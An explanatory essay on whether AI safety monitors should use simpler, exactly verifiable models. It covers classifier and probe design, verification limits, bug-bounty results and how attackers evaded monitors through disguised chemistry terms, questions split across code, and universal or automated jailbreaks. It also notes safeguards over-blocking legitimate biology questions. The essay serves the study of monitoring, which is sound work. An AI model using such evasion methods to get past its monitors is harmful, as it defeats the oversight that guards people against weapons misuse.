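# Should AI safety monitors be built from simpler models that can be verified exactly?

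## What safety monitors do and what it means to verify one exactly

A safety monitor is a system that reads the inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions of an AI model, called the guarded model, and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users still find ways around the refusals, so companies add monitors as a separate layer. Common targets are requests for help with chemical or biological weapons or computer attacks and, where a model operates a computer by itself, destructive commands.

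Most monitors in use are neural networks, and their developers know how reliable they are only from testing. For some simpler kinds of model, a computer can prove how the model behaves on every input in a large set. Whether developers should build monitors from these simpler models depends on how useful the proofs are and how much harm the models would fail to catch.

### Where a monitor sits

An input monitor reads the user's prompt before the guarded model answers, and an output monitor reads the answer as it appears. Either can miss harm that shows only when the prompt and answer are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent by itself. Others split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, which made the prompt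 look innocent. The paper presents the latest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which counters these attacks with a monitor that reads the whole exchange.

A monitor can also use the guarded model's internal activations. A language model encodes each piece of text as a long vector of these activations, called a representation, and a probe is a small classifier, often linear, that developers train on those vectors. The guarded model already computes the vectors, so running a probe adds almost no computation, whereas a second language model of similar ability can double the computation for each request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put such probes into its Gemini models.

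Agents are models that run commands and edit files, so their monitors need to judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. Its designers give it the user's messages and the agent's commands but remove the agent's explanations, because a persuasive rationalisation could sway the verdict.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

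Most of these monitors compute a score s(x) for each input x and flag x when the score exceeds a threshold τ. A missed detection is a harmful input that scores at or below τ, and a false positive is a harmless input that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags. Lowering τ reduces missed detections but increases false positives. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, developers can tolerate only a very low false positive rate. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000.

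The coding monitor's fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary commands and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first stage blocks, cut false positives to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The test included only 52 real dangerous cases, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

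Later figures for the same product look better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor missed 11 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers, and 7 per cent of a set of synthetic attacks after engineers had hardened it. Anthropic had improved the monitor in the meantime, but the test sets also differed, and a miss rate depends on both the monitor and the inputs. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic.

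### Running a monitor and querying it

All those figures come from running a monitor on one input at a time and counting the results. A query is a question about a monitor's behaviour over a set or distribution of inputs, such as whether any input in the set goes unflagged. Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads) allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens.

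Proving anything about such a set requires a specification, which states precisely what the monitor must do. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes specifications in a standard form, as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on inputs and Ψ is a condition on outputs. Verification means determining whether every input that satisfies Φ produces an output that satisfies Ψ. A certificate is a proof that this holds, in a form a computer can check. For a monitor, Ψ is easy to write down as s(x) > τ, but Φ is hard because it has to pick out the harmful inputs.

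A monitor small enough to analyze by hand can illustrate the main kinds of query. Suppose it has two numerical features, x₁ for how strongly a prompt concerns a toxin and x₂ for how strongly it concerns medical treatment. The monitor computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and flags any prompt that scores above 0.

A check of the *worst case over a set* tests whether the minimum of s(x) over all x in a region R is greater than τ. Let R contain every point with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest where x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, at (1, 1), where it equals 1. The monitor therefore flags all of the infinitely many points in R. If x₂ can be as large as 3, the lowest score is −1, at (1, 3), and that point is a counterexample. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the final layer of neural monitors. With weights wᵢ, a constant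 b, and features that range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score before the last squashing function is Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b, which can be computed in one pass over the features. The proof covers only that layer, not the much larger network that turns text into features.

*Probability under a distribution.* What is Pr[s(x) > τ] when x comes from a distribution D? Suppose that for harmful prompts, x₁ and x₂ follow independent bell curves with means 2 and 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The score then follows a bell curve with mean 3.5 and variance 2² + 1² = 5, and it exceeds 0 with probability 0.94.

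*Conditional probability with some inputs unseen.* This is Pr[s(x) > τ | x_o], the probability that the monitor flags a prompt given only x_o, the part of the input it has. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ is unknown, the monitor flags the prompt whenever x₂ is below 2, which has probability 0.93. Real monitors have missing inputs whenever an answer is only partly written or designers deliberately withhold part of the record.

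The last two answers have no sampling error, but they assume that the bell curves describe harmful prompts correctly, which exact calculation does not test.

### Exact answers, bounds and estimates

An exact answer is the true answer to a query, computed without sampling or approximation. A sound bound is a weaker result, a proven limit that the true answer cannot cross but may be far from. Suppose two units inside a network always compute the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks each unit's range separately gives only the bound that it lies between −1 and 1. That bound is correct but may be too loose to prove anything useful. A statistical estimate is computed from a sample and holds with a stated confidence for inputs from the same source as the sample.

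The programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lets a verifier return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A program that searched for attacks and returned "true" when it found none would be complete but unsound. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, is also complete but unsound if one treats a failed attack as proof of safety.

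Verifiers that rely on loose bounds err in the opposite direction and can report violations that do not exist, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. A verifier can expose such a false alarm by running the supposed counterexample through the network. It can then split the problem into smaller cases, where the bounds are tighter, and try again.

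A sound proof must also apply to the network as it runs in deployment. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with real numbers, while deployed networks round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 if the addition is done first, but it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. They used such differences to build networks that behave one way under analysis and another in use, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

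Properties can also be local or global. A local property covers the neighbourhood of one input. For example, it might require that no change smaller than ε to a particular prompt alters the verdict. A global property covers a whole region of inputs. Fukuda and colleagues use one that requires any two inputs in the region within ε of each other to receive outputs within δ of each other. Both of these properties describe stability, and a monitor that never flagged anything would satisfy them, so a useful specification for a monitor has to refer to harm.

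### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers draw 10,000 harmful prompts at random from a fixed source and the monitor flags every one. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/10,000, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher miss rate, the chance of at least one miss would be more than 95 per cent. The general rule, an upper limit of 3/n after n trials without a failure, is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications.

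The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may lie anywhere below it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) says of two thousand clean runs that "zero is not a rate". Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,000. A monitor at the upper limit would let through 300 of every million harmful prompts, and testers would need three million clean trials to lower that limit to one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests.

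The rule also assumes independent trials, but test prompts often come in families that share a template. If each family has 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur's correction reduces 10,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

The other assumption, that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, no longer holds when an attacker chooses the prompts. If all of a monitor's misses fall in a region that the test source almost never reaches but attackers reach almost every time, the clean test result and the arithmetic based on it can be correct while nearly every attack succeeds. Without some link between the two sources, the 3 in 10,000 figure doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed.

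Kaur still sees some value in testing. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts when failures are rare. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it involves, and someone has to measure those two percentages on systems already known to be weak or strong.

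### Why simpler models are easier to query

Exact answers usually require giving up some expressive power, which is the range of functions or distributions that a class of models can represent at a given size. For example, a query to a probability model over 50 yes-or-no features might require a sum over all of their settings, about 10^15 terms. If the model is a product of 50 factors with one feature each, the sum becomes a product of 50 two-term sums. But this structure also makes every feature independent of the others, so if each feature records whether a certain word appears, the model cannot represent any tendency of two words to occur together.

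Neural networks, by contrast, are hard to verify exactly. They can encode any logical formula, so a method that always found a network's worst case could also determine whether any formula can be satisfied. No known algorithm solves that problem quickly in every case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice.

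Models between these extremes have no single ranking, because a class of models can allow efficient exact answers to some kinds of query and not others. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares ways of representing logical knowledge by how compact they are and by which queries they can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the representation's size. For probability models, *Tractable probabilistic modeling with probabilistic circuits* (Vergari, 2024) calls a class of queries tractable on a class of models if computing the exact answer always takes time polynomial in the model's size.

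*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares a single linear unit, a multilayer neural network and a free binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that never checks the same feature twice on any path.

| Query | Decision diagram | Linear unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features to change in order to flip the verdict | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
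| Smallest set of features that fixes the verdict whatever the rest are | NP-complete | polynomial time | believed harder than NP-complete |

The query in the top row matters directly to a monitor because it measures how much of a prompt an attacker must alter. That query is easy to answer with the diagram, while the other is hard. Probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products under structural rules, also make some queries easy and others hard. With the right structure, they can sum over any subset of their variables in time proportional to their size. But Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations* that, unless two circuits have matching structures, multiplying them into a third such circuit is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Knowing that a query takes time polynomial in the model's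 size also leaves open how large a simple model must be to recognise what a neural network recognises.

### Five positions and three disputes

Defenders of learned classifiers argue that a neural monitor that has withstood long and skilled attack is the best protection available. Advocates of probabilistic circuits want monitors that give exact probabilities, including when part of the input is missing. Advocates of trees and rules favor verifiable learning, which means training a restricted class of models chosen because a computer can check their properties efficiently. Researchers who verify neural networks as they are would keep the stronger detector and prove whatever they can about it. In a hybrid design, a learned model reads the messy text and an exact checker applies fixed rules to what the model extracts.

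They disagree about three things: whether anyone can specify harm precisely enough for a proof about it to be meaningful, how much harmful material a less expressive monitor would miss that a neural one would catch, and whether a guarantee still holds when an adversary studies the monitor and then chooses the inputs.

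## The case for learned classifiers tested by attack

Defenders of learned classifiers point out that harm depends on what a text means. Growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards a weapon or a live vaccine. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why monitors have difficulty distinguishing weapons work from medicine. Computer security poses the same problem. Anthropic's published rules for the monitors around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, forbid debugging malware but allow taking malware apart to study it. Whether tasks such as breaking into a network to test its defences are acceptable depends on who does them and with whose permission.

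Proponents also argue that no list of forbidden words can capture such distinctions, so a monitor has to interpret text, and only large learned models do this well when the text is disguised, technical or multilingual. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. However, classifiers they trained from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet was given only instructions and examples.

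Nobody can prove much about a learned classifier. Its defenders reply that a proof covers only the inputs someone has managed to define, whereas developers can pay skilled people to break a monitor, retrain it on the attacks they find, and measure how much harder it is to break again. Anthropic sets a standard of this sort in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. It expects its classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it promises quick repairs if anyone publishes a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets round a model's safeguards on most or all harmful questions in a domain.

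### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of this approach. They start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid content on purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

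The researchers then used a language model to turn the rules into training examples. The model had no safety training, so it would not refuse to write questions in every category along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated further attacks, and contractors supplied harmless conversations to limit false positives.

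With this data the researchers trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. The answer classifier works on a stream. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let pₜ be the estimate after t tokens. Training reduces the sum, over all tokens, of

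−[y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. A second term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text.

In use, the system cannot take back a decision to stop, so the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal. The researchers therefore trained on a mixture,

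(1 − ω)pₜ + ω max(p₁, …, pₜ),

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Repair follows the same route as construction. When testers find a gap, developers edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

### Human attackers against the 2025 version

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, and 183 of them were active over two months. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

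The attackers submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine reached that level on more than six questions. The most successful attacker got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to six questions, counting all attempts together. A language model graded the answers against lists of expected facts, and the researchers think many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

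The classifiers prevented many more qualifying answers than Claude's safety training did. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave qualifying answers 16 per cent of the time. This rate was low because attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions. Claude's safety training reduced it only to 14 per cent. Adding the prompt classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent.

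But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A monitor that refuses so much will block many attacks too, so its success is weak evidence that a monitor practical enough for a company to use would also work.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection can matter when a weapon takes many steps to make. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate their most successful attacker achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a universal jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on the others. This is why these tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

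The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a much longer list of permitted content. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without classifiers. The system needed 23.7 per cent more computing power, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

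Those tests were automated, but in February 2025 Anthropic also put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The prototype had withstood a comparable amount of effort in its earlier trial.

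Participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed any weakness it found.

### A cheaper monitor that reads the whole exchange

The 2025 design judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to produce exchanges that looked harmful only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then reads the answer together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens, as the guarded model writes. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training, but it was larger than the old answer classifier, so monitoring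 took 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, the team arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the main classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because they use some extra compute but do not by themselves block a user. It passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. The drawback is that the main classifier never checks harmful exchanges that the small one misses.

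The first stage now accounted for most of the cost, so the team turned to linear probes on the guarded model's activations. At token t the probe estimates the probability of harm as

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ψₜ is a single list of the model's activations at that token from all its layers. Training sets the weights w, one for each activation, and the constant b. The raw score zₜ = w · ψₜ + b is called a logit, and σ converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half.

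Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so during training the team averages the logits over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M, with M = 16.

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have logits of −2. Without smoothing, the probe would put the probability of harm above 99.9 per cent. Averaging all sixteen logits gives −1.4, which lowers the probability to about 20 per cent. If all sixteen tokens had logits of 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88 per cent, so steady evidence still produces a high probability. In deployment the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

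Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. The team therefore weights the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit. A token with an averaged logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the training loss. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still receives a heavy weight.

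Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4 per cent on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as its main one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

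A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be, but it doesn't make a strong case for simpler monitors. Its weighted sum can separate harmful from harmless text only because the guarded model, a very large network, has already encoded the difference in its activations.

The final system puts these parts together. The probe reads everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an exchange classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two logits:

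z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If an attacker lowers the classifier's logit to −2 while the probe's stays at 3, the combined logit is still 0.75. Combining them helps because the probe's scores agree less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores do with each other, so one can often catch what the other misses. The system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the guarded model's computation, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 version.

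### How often attackers broke each system

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each design, including their own version of the 2025 design. Attackers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Because some systems received far more attacks than others, the team compared vulnerabilities per query.

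| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Queries per vulnerability | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

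Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack drew out answers to all eight questions with even half the detail.

These counts are too small to rank the systems firmly. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities were independent, the chance of finding at most one would be e⁻³·⁷(1 + 3.7), or about 12 per cent, so luck could explain the final system's apparent lead. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is somewhat firmer evidence of progress. That comparison is still rough because the guarded models differed, and the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade.

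The cascade's results also depended on who attacked it. In the bounty, no single jailbreak got answers to every question that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty was therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do. The final system's figures come from the same kind of bounty, so they don't show how it would fare against those experts.

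Automated attacks have also beaten deployed classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used one to find universal jailbreaks against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025.

A successful jailbreak can still leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one and to 49 per cent under the other. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

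### False alarms in a million exchanges

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is equivalent to 3,800 extra refusals in a million exchanges. The new system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic during a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 500 exchanges in a million. Anthropic describes the change as an 87 per cent drop, but the two figures come from different kinds of measurement.

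In the table above, Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design refused 730 exchanges in a million in production, and the final system refused 500, about a third fewer. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused even fewer, at 380 and 360. The final system's clearest advantage over those two is that it uses less compute.

Even at 500 flags per million exchanges, most flags may be false alarms, so a flag by itself is poor evidence against a user. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are dangerous and the monitor catches all of them. Then 490 of the 500 flags, or 98 per cent, are false alarms. At 3,800 flags per million, the share would be 99.7 per cent.

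Sharma and colleagues also found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The rate of false positives also depends on how broad the rules are. When they applied their improved method to the constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, false positives were about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

Claude Fable 5 needed still broader protection because Anthropic wanted to block advanced computer attacks as well as weapons work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 in a million. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many exchanges. Most users whose requests triggered the safeguards received an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. Like the 2026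 design, Fable 5's safeguards needed little computation, but they apparently did not match its very low rate of false alarms.

### Testing and repair around Claude Fable 5

The safeguards against using Fable 5 for computer attacks have the same structure as the 2026 system, with a probe that screens all traffic and a trained classifier that examines what the probe flags. Anthropic trained them mainly on long tasks in which the model acts by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build working exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, though on average only after 27 turns.

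Anthropic combined its own tests with those of outsiders. An automated attacker completed 73 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.8, both under their normal safeguards, but only 5 per cent with Fable 5. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. However, they attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself, and could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private bounty on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

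Expert testers got further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions about computer attacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made the guarded Opus 4.8 exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser after spending five days adapting a method it had developed on earlier safeguards. It spent about five more days on the automated method of Davies and colleagues without finding a universal jailbreak.

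The first public test of repairing a classifier after an attack came within days of Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality. By the end of the month the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

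The episode supports the claim that developers can repair learned monitors quickly. It also shows that test results can go out of date quickly, because the bounty figures from early June are for a classifier that Anthropic later replaced. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

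Anthropic regards the Amazon finding as minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch. To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools has a severity of 0. The same monitor failure can therefore become less severe over time just because other models catch up. The scale is a sensible way to measure danger, but a monitor could fail often without any of its failures being rated severe.

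Developers can also repair a monitor that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most people asking them had legitimate purposes. In August 2026 it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not rely on the model.

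The rules a monitor must enforce keep changing. At midsummer Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, states that any user may have the new model search source code for vulnerabilities. A proof that a monitor enforced the summer's rules would have had to be redone when Fable 5.1 appeared in September. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and the new model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

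Learned monitors may also improve as the models they guard improve. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after it responds. More capable models gave better assessments. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking but may be workable for selecting conversations for human review. The detection figures measure agreement with another learned model, so they do not account for harm that both models miss. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had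 not identified.

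## The case for probabilistic circuits

Researchers who develop probabilistic circuits want to calculate exact probabilities, such as the probability that a monitor flags a prompt drawn from a given distribution, or that a half-written answer will end up harmful. A bounty can't provide these, because it shows only which attacks its participants found. In his lecture on circuits, Vergari says exactness gives the "highest guarantee possible". He thinks it can be crucial where safety is at stake, and says exact methods can also run much faster than approximate ones.

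Sampling is the usual alternative, but it works worst on rare events. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) makes this criticism of methods that steer language models by sampling possible continuations.

In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Choi (2023) argues that trustworthy AI needs models that can answer many kinds of question, including ones nobody foresaw. A probability model over all the features can score half a prompt by averaging over the possible values of the missing features, while a classifier trained on complete prompts has no principled way to do this.

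A circuit's calculations can be exact even if the model itself is inaccurate. Vergari acknowledges on one of his slides that "we always perform tractable inference over an approximate model". He argues that the alternatives approximate too, either by sampling or by fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. With a circuit, the approximation happens once, when someone fits the model to data, and every later calculation is exact for the fitted model.

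### From inputs to a probability

Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, proposed circuits as a common framework for many older models that allow exact calculation. A circuit is a network with three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A product node multiplies the values of its children, which treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, which makes it a mixture. If pₙ(x) is the value of node n for an input x, then

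- pₙ(x) = fₙ(x) for an input node with distribution fₙ,
- pₙ(x) = ∏ p_c(x), over the children c, for a product node,
- pₙ(x) = Σ θ_c p_c(x), over the children c, for a sum node whose weights θ_c are positive and add up to 1.

The value at the root, the last node, is the probability of x. A computer finds it in a single pass from the inputs to the root, in time proportional to the number of connections. Developers can train circuits by gradient descent, like neural networks, and Vergari describes circuits with billions of parameters in his lecture.

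A spam filter with two yes-or-no features shows the arithmetic. One message in ten is spam. Links appear in 80 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of other mail, and new accounts send 90 per cent of spam and 20 per cent of other mail. The two features are independent within each class. The root of the circuit is a sum node with weights 0.1 for spam and 0.9 for other mail. Each class has a product node below the root, which multiplies an input node for the link by an input node for the account's age.

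For a message with a link from a new account, the spam branch contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 and the other branch 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. The probability of spam is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80.

If the account's age is unknown, the filter sets both age inputs to 1, because every account is either new or old. The branches then contribute 0.08 and 0.09, and the probability of spam is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. This is the correct average over the two possible ages.

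For a message with a link from an old account, the branches contribute 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, so the probability of spam is 0.008 / 0.080 = 0.10. A filter that flags messages above 0.5 therefore misses spam of this kind. A worst-case query that checks whether every message with a link is flagged returns this case as a counterexample.

A message without a link never has a spam probability above 0.10, so the filter flags only messages that have a link and come from a new account. One can calculate, without sending any test messages, that it catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of other mail.

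### Which structure makes which query easy

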